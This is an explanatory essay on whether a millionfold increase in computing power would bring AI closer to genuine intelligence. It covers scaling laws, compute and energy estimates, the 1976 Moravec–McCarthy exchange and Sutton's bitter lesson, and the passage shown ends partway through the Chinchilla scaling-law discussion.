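# Would a million times more computing power bring AI closer to genuine intelligence?

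## What does the claim say, and how much is a million times more computing power?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do what seems to take intelligence in people, such as holding a conversation, writing a program or proving a theorem. The best-known systems today are large language models. Each is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training on text sets their values automatically. Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Researchers call the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system its *compute*, and count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point.

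Compute has grown very quickly for more than a decade, and the abilities of AI systems have grown with it. The sceptical claim is that AI with a million times today's computing power would still be no closer to genuine intelligence, because power is not what is missing. Nobody in particular seems to have coined that wording, but John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, held a version of the claim in 1976, and later writers have said much the same of "bigger" or "faster" computers without giving a number.

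### Where the compute goes

Developers begin with *pretraining*. The model works through a very large body of text and, at every point, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It does this trillions of times.

The *loss* is the average error of the model's predictions, so lower is better. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.1. Its perplexity is 8, so loss is also called log-perplexity (or, in information theory, cross-entropy). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes loss as a measure of how well a raw pretrained model can compress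 the information in text.

*Reinforcement learning* comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a science problem or writing a piece of code, and a grader (often another program) scores each attempt. The training program then makes the kinds of steps that led to high scores more likely. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, so it doesn't measure the skill the model gains there, which is now considerable. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, that the later stages of training have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more.

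After training, developers and users can still apply compute to each problem, which is called *test-time compute*. Without any change to its parameters, the model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many attempts from which a checking procedure picks the best.

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to many training runs, for how loss falls as model size, data and compute grow. The *scaling hypothesis* is the much stronger claim that general intelligence will come largely from applying known methods at greater scale. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods or data that lets developers reach the same result with less compute. If a new run uses four times as many operations as last year's, and better methods make each operation achieve as much as three did last year, its *effective compute* is twelve times as large.

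### Three views of what power can do

In Mind Matters' *Computers Are Getting Faster But Are They Getting Smarter?* (2021), the engineer Eric Holloway flatly denied that more computing power brings AI closer to genuine intelligence, even if it comes from quantum computers or computers made of DNA. His reason is that every computer is basically a Turing machine, the idealised device that Alan Turing described in the 1930s, with a tape, a set of symbols and a few simple operations. A faster machine finishes sooner, but the slowest one could eventually compute the same thing. Marks makes the same point in *AI Just Needs a Bigger Truck!* with a story about a man who loses money buying tomatoes at two dollars a pound and selling them at one, and whose accountant tells him he needs a bigger truck.

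Mind Matters' *For Computers, Smart Is Not the Same Thing as Fast* (2021) uses the equation x + 2 = 5 to show that a computer's program matters more than its speed. The world's fastest supercomputer tries only negative numbers and never finishes, while a pocket calculator starts at zero, counts upwards and finds the answer on its fourth try.

That is true, but it matters less for modern AI than it appears to. Machine learning uses most of its computing power to *find* the program, because training is a search for good parameter values, and a more powerful machine can search for better ones. Holloway's argument has a different weakness. Holloway counts a system as smart only if it can still produce unexpected output after someone fully knows its parts and their interactions, and assumes that a Turing machine can model every physical process. By that standard a human brain isn't smart either,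 unless the mind is more than physical. The view is stronger without either argument. It is then the claim that AI lacks some ingredient, perhaps a theory of how minds work or a property such as understanding, that no amount of arithmetic will supply. Wilks (2019), an AI researcher, took a related but more modest view, that recognising patterns depends on a large and well-indexed memory, and found it hard to connect raw speed with any advance in a program's intelligence.

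Others think more computing power is necessary but not sufficient. Genewein and colleagues report a relatively broad consensus that current methods will not reach human-level general intelligence without changes. Researchers are trying to add working memory without a fixed limit, learning that continues after training ends, and reliable decision-making in changing environments. They also explain why the effects of computing power and better methods are so hard to separate. If intelligence is largely a search through possible moves, proofs or plans, then more computing power allows more search and so more intelligence. But brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess. The breakthroughs came from better search methods, which made the computing power useful but also needed it to work well.

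How much this view differs from believing in scale depends on how big the missing pieces are. Genewein and colleagues class the additions on their list as evolutions of current methods, which a large research community already works on with frontier-sized models. They reserve the term "paradigm shift" for something more drastic. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology was harsher, seeing "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI" (artificial general intelligence) because of the limited supply of high-quality text and commercial pressure for smaller models. Those objections apply to bigger pretraining runs, and they have less force now that so much compute goes into reinforcement learning and test-time reasoning.

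The remaining view is that capability depends largely on scale. Altman (2025), the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* that, as a rule of thumb, a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Taken literally, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so a millionfold increase adds six times that amount. People who hold this view can still think methods matter. They often appeal to what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson, the observation that general methods that use more compute keep beating methods built on human know-how. On this reading, the general methods already exist, and compute determines how much they can achieve.

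Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, presents the debate as a dialogue between a sceptic and a believer. The sceptic doubts that there will ever be enough data and compute. The believer replies that if a shortage of text is the only obstacle, then a model whose basic structure fits into a few hundred lines of code would have become a human-level mind if the internet had been larger. The believer finds it astonishing that a sceptic would concede this.

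Specialists disagree on this question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, finds that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Some of the disagreement is about what the words mean.

### What "genuine intelligence" and "closer" can mean

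AI researchers' forecasts can change greatly depending on how the target is defined. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which sounds like a similar target, was 2116, 69 years later.

"Genuine intelligence" can mean AGI, usually defined as a system that matches a typical human on most cognitive tasks. RAND refers instead to most economically valuable work. The standard is demanding because it is broad. AI systems have already constructed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, a famous open problem, and moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Genewein and colleagues mention both achievements and call current models superhuman in many respects, but still short of AGI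 because they are not general enough.

Intelligence can also mean learning new skills efficiently. A person who picks up a card game in ten minutes learns more efficiently than a system that needed a million games, even if the system plays better. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* makes this complaint with a supposed gap: if AI needs 2,500 times more experience than a human to learn the same thing, giving it that much more does not make the two equal. When Genewein and colleagues compare AI with a theoretically ideal learner, they say that the right thing to compare is the architecture together with its training algorithm, not the finished model. This separates the model's skill from the learning efficiency of the procedure that produced it. A larger training run could improve the skill and leave the efficiency much as it was, but whether it does has to be tested.

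Or it can mean real understanding. *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* distinguishes *strong AI*, the idea that a machine could think, be conscious and genuinely understand by virtue of running a program, from weak AI, which aims only to simulate intelligent behaviour. The terms come from the philosopher John Searle, who argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. (In looser use, "strong AI" is just another name for AGI.)

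Feser (2026) argues similarly against the claim that intelligence is a functional property, one that different materials could realise equally well. An intelligent thing need not be built like a human, but Feser is right that this gives us no reason to call a stone intelligent. Nobody's case for AI rests on that point alone, though, because language models answer questions and stones do not. The dispute is over whether answering well is evidence of understanding. Even people who care mainly about performance worry about what produces it. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI does not think or reason as humans do, and how to measure machine cognition better.

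"Closer" is just as vague. Most simply, a system gets closer when it becomes better at the same tasks. This assumes a scale of intelligence, and Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, denies that anyone has justified one. Brock notes that the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter found about seventy definitions of intelligence when they collected them from experts, and quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that intelligence "is what the tests test". The objection weakens Altman's formula, which puts "intelligence" in an equation, but we can still count how many tasks a system can do.

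A project also gets closer to its goal when one obstacle is removed. A rocket builder who gets enough fuel is closer to reaching the moon, even without an engine. Anyone who thinks compute is necessary but not sufficient for genuine intelligence should accept that a millionfold increase brings AI closer in this sense, if compute is still in short supply.

In a third sense, getting closer to genuine intelligence means gaining a new kind of property. The sceptics' favourite image for this is a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, used it to illustrate what he called the first-step fallacy. The monkey gets a little nearer to the moon, but climbing trees will never get it there. Luciano Floridi, another philosopher, gave a stricter version in the Financial Times, in which the treetop is the end of the journey and not a step towards the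 moon. The versions differ because Dreyfus counts physical distance, while Floridi counts only progress along a route that could reach the moon. Neither version shows that AI is in the monkey's position. The image also needs a distinction that Floridi draws in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence Is H.A.L*, between being better at accomplishing tasks, as a dishwasher is, and being better at thinking, which a dishwasher is not.

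So two people can look at the same result, disagree about whether AI has come closer to genuine intelligence, and both be right. One may mean that AI now does more of what people do, and the other that it still understands nothing. The sceptical claim about a million times more computing power is boldest if it means that performance would not improve at all, and hardest to test if it is about understanding.

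### From 10^26 to 10^32

The size of the increase is easier to specify. Large training runs in 2026 use about 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released this year used less than that, according to Kaplan. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the number includes reinforcement learning. A reply there points out that the largest models could still have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of them. The research group Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites government thresholds of similar size, 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in an American framework for controlling advanced models.

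A millionfold increase is six *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten, and takes a training run from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* gives 4 × 10^21 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, or roughly 70 times more at each step. A millionfold increase is a little more than three steps of that size. 10^32 FLOP is still a thousand times less than the 10^35 that the sceptic in Patel's dialogue estimated for human-level thought, though that estimate applied to pretraining with 2023 methods.

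Something that grows by a factor of *g* every year reaches a million times its present size after 6 / log10(*g*) years. According to Genewein and colleagues, hardware has delivered about 1.5 times more compute per dollar each year for six decades, and spending on compute has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Together these have raised the compute of the largest training runs about fourfold a year. Better algorithms add a factor of perhaps three, so effective compute grows by a factor of 1.5 × 2.5 × 3, or 11.25, each year. They round this down to ten and call the
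 estimate conservative.

Epoch AI estimates a slightly higher rate for frontier language models, fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six. As a separate check, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

| What grows | Yearly factor | Years to a millionfold increase |
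| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute per dollar of hardware | 1.5 | 34 |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3 | 12 |
| Compute of the largest training runs (Genewein and colleagues) | 4 | 10 |
| Compute of frontier language models (Epoch AI) | 5 | 8.6 |
| Effective compute | 10 | 6 |

The ten-year figure depends on growth in spending that cannot last until the million is reached. Over a decade, growth of 1.5 times a year in hardware value compounds to a factor of about 58, and growth of 2.5 times a year in spending compounds to about 9,500. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion already, and 9,500 times that is about 80 times the yearly output of the world economy. A single run could take a larger share of the total than it does today, but that would help only a little.

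Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that the industry had advanced AI computing a million times in ten years and would do so again in the next ten. In *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says $7 trillion isn't needed for AI*, Shilov compares the V100 chip of 2018, which performs 125 trillion operations a second, with the later H200, which performs 1,979 trillion. That is a sixteenfold increase, so the rest of Huang's million would have to come from something other than the speed of a single chip.

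Buying more chips would not close the gap either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, so giving them all of it would have multiplied their supply by five at most. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site in late 2025 could complete more than 20 such runs a month, and expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to complete more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. At 225 runs a month and 2 × 10^25 FLOP per run, the Wisconsin site would need about 1,850 years to perform 10^32 FLOP.

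### The electricity

Energy sets a firmer limit than money. The H200's figure of 1,979 trillion operations a second assumes a shortcut that skips zeros, and without it the chip performs about half as many. The chip draws up to 700 watts, so at full speed without the shortcut it performs about 1.4 trillion operations per joule. Real training runs reach only part of full speed, and cooling and networking also use power, but newer chips are somewhat more efficient. A fair round figure is 10^12 FLOP per joule.

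At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 10^14 joules, or 28 gigawatt-hours, about what 2,600 American homes use in a year. A run of 10^32 FLOP, a million times larger, takes 10^20 joules, or about 28,000 terawatt-hours (TWh). The world generates a little over 30,000 TWh of electricity in a year. The world's data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency, so this single run would use about 57 times as much. Even if the chips were five times more efficient than assumed, it would still use more than eleven times as much.

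The philosopher Toby Ord reached a similar total by a different method. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* reports his calculation that scaling up the reinforcement learning of language models by as much again as developers already have would take a million new data centres and five times the electricity that the Earth generates in a year. The article concludes that this is physically impossible. That is too strong, because the calculation assumes that technology doesn't improve, so it rules out only scaling up that far with more of the same machines.

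Much of the increase would have to come from better chips or better methods. Chips would need to become roughly a hundred times more efficient for a run of 10^32 FLOP to use 1 per cent of the world's electricity. If efficiency improved as fast as compute per dollar has, at 1.5 times a year, that would take about eleven years. Better methods could shorten the wait for a millionfold increase in *effective* compute. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year (other estimates are higher), methods alone would supply a factor of a thousand in a little over six years. The physical run would then need 10^29 FLOP and, even on today's chips, about 28 TWh, or 6 per cent of what data centres used in 2025.

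## What happened after a researcher asked for a millionfold increase in 1976?

In May 1976, Hans Moravec, a doctoral student at Stanford University, was trying to make a robot see. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), he estimated that the computers in AI laboratories were about a million times too weak to match a human brain, and blamed this for the field's disappointing results. His adviser, John McCarthy, replied later that month with a page of objections.

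AI laboratories usually used the PDP-10, which executed just under a million instructions per second (1 MIPS). Moravec compared AI's situation to the history of flight. Birds had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but inventors struggled while their engines were too weak. With enough power even a roof shingle will fly, and inventors could refine the aerodynamics once they had something in the air. Similarly, AI researchers with more power could try out schemes that were still impractical, keep the ones that worked and use the improved programs to build better ones. Moravec called power an essential ingredient that most of his colleagues had left out, without claiming it was all AI needed, and expected it to speed up the search for ideas.

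### Where the million came from

Moravec reached the figure in two ways, one of which started from the eye. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated an image as a million points. Neurons near the retina perform simple operations on the image, such as picking out edges or movement. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one such operation, so if it does as much computation for its thickness as the retina, it applies about a thousand operations to each image. At ten images a second, that is 10,000 whole-image operations a second. A carefully hand-coded program on the PDP-10 took 160 seconds to do one, which made the visual system 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, times as fast. Moravec divided this by roughly ten, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

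Moravec's other method was to count changes of state. He assumed the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to switch a thousand times a second. That gives 40 trillion bits a second, compared with at most about ten million for the PDP-10. The ratio is about four million rather than one million, but he only wanted the order of magnitude.

Moravec also expected the gap to close quickly. A small computer not much weaker than the PDP-10 already cost about a thousand dollars, so a million of them would cost a billion. He predicted that prices would fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, reducing the cost to a million dollars by 1986.

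### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy's *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) begins by doubting Moravec's whole conclusion. McCarthy saw "no guarantee" that the current ideas in AI could produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec wanted. He believed that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. But he granted that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the millionfold increase. These positions are consistent because ideas were the bottleneck and more power might help people find them. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that McCarthy jokingly put the shortage at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

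McCarthy's best objection was to Moravec's claim that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them. McCarthy called this "simply false". By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could apply all thousand operations to one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer model would need only about nine hours. If speed was the only problem, he should have been able to demonstrate vision on a single picture, slowly. He couldn't, because nobody knew which thousand operations to apply.

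Figures for a much later vision system suggest that both men had a point. The PDP-10 was fast enough to run a good vision program, as McCarthy said, but far too slow to find one by training. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites an estimate for ResNet-152, a neural network that recognises what is in a photograph. The network needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image, and training it took about 10^19. Ignoring its tiny memory, a PDP-10 running at a million operations a second could have classified an image in under three hours, but training the network would have taken it more than 300,000 years.

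### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec later made the estimate more carefully. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, took the retina as a conversion rate between nerve tissue and computer instructions, since biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. The calculation has three steps:

1. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement in each image, and processes about ten images a second.
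2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10^14 instructions a second.

In the 1980s he had scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The predicted dates also changed, as his 2004 account describes.

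| When Moravec made the estimate | Operations per second to match a brain | When the hardware would arrive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-1970s | 10^12 | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | In about 20 years, in a supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | By 2020 or 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
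| Late 1990s | 10^14 | By about 2030, in a $1,000 computer |

Part of the delay comes from a change of target, from a national project to a home computer. But the estimate itself also rose a hundredfold, and the evidence for it was weak. Moravec checked it against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. The two figures agree if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec thought that plausible but gave no independent reason for the fraction, so the agreement does little to support his estimate. In the *PEER COMMENTARY ON MORAVEC'S PAPER* (1998), the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is a flat, highly specialised sheet, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute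 much more. Sandberg's rough count, based on signals between columns of cortical neurons, was 10^16 operations a second.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of making the estimate. He gives less weight to the kind of calculation Moravec did, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and nobody is sure how much arithmetic it takes to reproduce everything a retina does. He relies more on estimates of what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the same tasks. These suggest that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second is enough. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 per cent. He describes the numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations, but Moravec's last two estimates fall within the 10^13 to 10^17 range.

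The hardware forecasts after the first two held up well. Carlsmith lists the V100 chip at about 10^14 FLOP per second for roughly $10,000. By 2020, $10,000 bought ten times the computing power that Moravec had predicted in the mid-1980s for 2020 or 2030, but this did not produce a human-level mind. Carlsmith's estimates assume the right software, which he says may be very hard to create, and he adds that training a system takes far more computing power than running it.

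### Thirty years at one MIPS

The project that Moravec wanted in 1976 was never funded. By his 1998 account, general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Moravec (2000) explains in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that this happened because funding shrank after the early 1960s, when AI researchers had used the supercomputers of the day. As computers became cheaper, laboratories bought more machines of the same power instead of more powerful ones. By the mid-1980s researchers could each have a $10,000 workstation, but it still ran at about 1 MIPS. Many researchers also believed, as McCarthy did, that they didn't need more power.

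Robots made slow progress over those decades. Around 1980 the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a television camera, took five hours to get through a 30-metre obstacle course. After 1990 the power available to individual AI programs doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to do things that had been impossible. Robot vehicles drove themselves across whole countries with little help, and ordinary computers could read print and recognise speech. In 1996 a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, so a 1-MIPS machine would have needed almost five years.

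The economist Robin Hanson saw a problem with this seemingly strong evidence for Moravec. He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought these fields needed faster machines, and had chosen problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew. Progress in the first group had tracked hardware, but that was little evidence that progress in the second would. Moravec replied that most of human intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. He thereby conceded that knowledge was a separate requirement, and in 1998 nobody knew how a machine could acquire so much of it. Language models have since done so by training on text, which takes enormous computing power, so Hanson's two kinds of problem were less separate than they seemed.

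### From AlexNet to 10^26 FLOP

Computing power went on to grow by far more than the millionfold increase that Moravec had asked for. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a neural network that identified objects in photographs, on 1.2 million labelled images. Training took five to six days on two graphics chips made for video games. Each chip could perform about 1.6 trillion operations a second at best. If each averaged a third of that, the training took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. AlexNet won that year's main image-recognition contest. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15 per cent of the pictures, against 26 per cent for the runner-up.

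In Epoch AI's data, the first model above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, released in February 2025.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with AlexNet | What it could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet (2012) | 5 × 10^17 | 1 | Choose a label for a photograph from 1,000 categories |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 40 million times | Hold a conversation, write short programs, pass many professional exams |
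| Large models of 2026 | 10^26 | 200 million times | Carry out long software projects, help prove open conjectures in mathematics |

AI has already had its millionfold increase, since training compute has grown more than a hundred-millionfold since 2012 alone. Computer speed has grown even more since Moravec's essay. Without the shortcut that skips zeros, one H200 chip performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, which is a billion times the speed of a 1-MIPS computer and the increase that McCarthy said might not be enough.

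McCarthy's prediction, however, was about a billion times more power with the ideas of 1976, and nobody has tested that. AlexNet relied mainly on layered networks that detect the same pattern anywhere in an image and an efficient way to train them, both of which researchers worked out largely in the 1980s. GPT-4 used a network design called the transformer, which dates from 2017. McCarthy was right that the field needed new ideas. But AlexNet's ideas were more than twenty years old when they beat the alternatives, and the biggest change in between was the supply of computing power and labelled photographs. McCarthy had also rejected what he took to be Moravec's argument for neural networks, that animals have them. He correctly wrote that evolution can't reach every possible design, but neural networks turned out to be the design that worked.

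### Sutton's lesson

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers keep underestimating computing power because they plan as if the amount available will stay the same. If it did, the best way to improve a program would be to build in what people know about the problem, and this does help at first. But much more computing power becomes available in only slightly more time than a typical research project takes. The built-in knowledge then stops helping and may even get in the way, while methods that can use the extra power do better. Sutton names two that seem to keep improving with more power: search, which tries out possibilities, and learning.

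His examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. The chess program that beat Kasparov relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program in human understanding of the game. Go programs succeeded the same way twenty years later, but they also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that did much more computation beat methods built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, researchers first wrote programs to look for edges and simple shapes, then replaced them with networks that learn what to look for.

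The vision example counts against Moravec's original plan as well as against his critics. The operations he counted in 1976 were hand-designed edge and motion detectors, and a million times more power would have let him run more of them. The later success came from using the power for learning. Sutton's lesson is therefore about general methods that can use computing power, and people have to invent those methods. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a reply, *A Better Lesson* (2019), within a week of Sutton's essay. Sutton's own account gives grounds for a reply, since he says that modern vision networks still use convolution, the built-in assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. This human knowledge about vision saves the network from learning the same pattern separately for every position.

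### Measuring the contribution of computing power

Sutton's cases are good ones, but he picked them himself and doesn't measure anything. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tried to measure how performance relates to computing power in five fields. They collected records of how well systems performed and how much computing power they used, fitted a straight line for performance against the logarithm of computing power, and calculated how much of the variation in performance the line accounts for.

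| Field | Data | Gain from ten times more computing power | Share of variation explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 31 observations, 1957–2019 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 observations, from 1990 onwards | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather | US temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | Error smaller by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 systems | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% |
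| Oil exploration | 33 observations of BP's offshore wells | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points, after removing the time trend | 85% |

Elo is a rating scale on which a player with a 200-point lead scores about three points out of every four. If the chess line continued, a millionfold increase in computing power would add 6 × 242, or 1,452 points, and the weaker program would score about one point in 4,000 games. If the weather line continued, the error of a three-day forecast would fall from 3 degrees to about 1. These gains are large, but each tenfold increase adds only as much as the one before. Altman's rule of thumb describes the same pattern, and in chess and weather forecasting people can measure the result.

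The percentages are less reliable than they look because computing power and algorithms both improved steadily for decades in all five fields. A line fitted to computing power alone attributes to it the effects of anything else that improved at the same time. Thompson and colleagues argue that the link is causal because engineers test it directly. American weather forecasters, for example, let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether twice the power would give a better forecast. Such tests show that more power helps, but not that it accounts for 88 per cent of the progress in chess. The paper itself cites an experiment indicating that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 processor.

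Some of the data are also sparse. The team went through about 200 papers on protein folding and found usable computing figures for only five systems. For oil, they had meant to study four companies but kept only BP. The BP result also depends heavily on the statistical model. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, that would add about 228 points to its success rate, which is impossible. The figures add up only because the model also assumes that drilling became 14 points harder every year. Chess and weather provide better evidence because they have longer records and direct tests.

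### Power and ideas

The history since 1976 is strong evidence that computing power affects what AI can do. Researchers got far more than the millionfold increase Moravec asked for, and machines now do things that nobody could make them do then. It also shows that a lack of power was an obstacle, because nobody could have trained even AlexNet on a PDP-10. This history is not evidence either way about whether any of these systems understands what it is doing.

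This history is much weaker evidence that computing power is enough. By Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first thirty years. GPT-4's training used about twenty times as many, yet GPT-4 fell well short of a capable adult in many respects. The comparison could be wrong by a factor of a hundred either way, and it ignores whatever evolution built into the brain beforehand, but it does not support the idea that matching the brain's number of operations is sufficient. Comparisons between recent models don't support it either. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any other model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that it lacked its rivals' better methods.

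The increase also came gradually. In the fourteen years since AlexNet, researchers have had time to adapt their methods to each new level of computing power and to use that power for the experiments that produced the next methods, much as Moravec had hoped. But when Hanson pressed him in 1998, Moravec said that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received 100 trillion operations a second, his estimate for a whole human brain.

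## What do scaling laws predict for a millionfold increase?

A large training run costs too much to repeat, so developers train many small models first and use them to predict how the large one will turn out. The scaling laws that they fit to these small runs also give a numerical answer for a millionfold increase, though only for loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. The most widely used law is

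L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens of text it trains on. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited text. The constants A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain if N and D were both infinite, so it acts as a floor.

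Training compute, C, depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. C is therefore about 6ND.

To fit the law, researchers train models with many combinations of N and D and record each model's final loss. A program then searches for the values of E, A, B, α and β that bring the formula's losses closest to the measured ones, usually giving less weight to runs that lie far off the curve. Researchers can then use the formula to predict the loss for a larger N and D than anyone has used in training.

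### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

An early and influential scaling law set no lower limit on the loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Each doubling of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. When they split compute optimally between model size and training text, the loss was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute. Under that law, a millionfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.3, roughly halving it.

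They did not expect the law to hold that far. Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss has to level off somewhere. They also found that two of their own formulas contradict each other at around 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that the law must break down by that point. Today's training runs of 10^26 FLOP are past the upper end of that range, so the halving is not a reliable forecast.

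Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute. The models had from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The team used three methods:

1. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
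2. They fixed nine levels of compute and varied the size of the model at each level to find the best one.
3. They fitted the formula above to all the final losses.

Hoffmann and colleagues found with all three methods that developers should increase parameters and text at about the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. As a test, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. This used as much compute as training an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every category they tried.

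Later work has mostly upheld this advice but corrected the constants in the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and found that the recommendation still held. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 240 of the runs from a published chart, reading model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour. The published constants did not fit these data, partly because they had been rounded. Shortening β from 0.2849 to 0.28 makes the data term about 13 per cent too large. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values, as the original team confirmed. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

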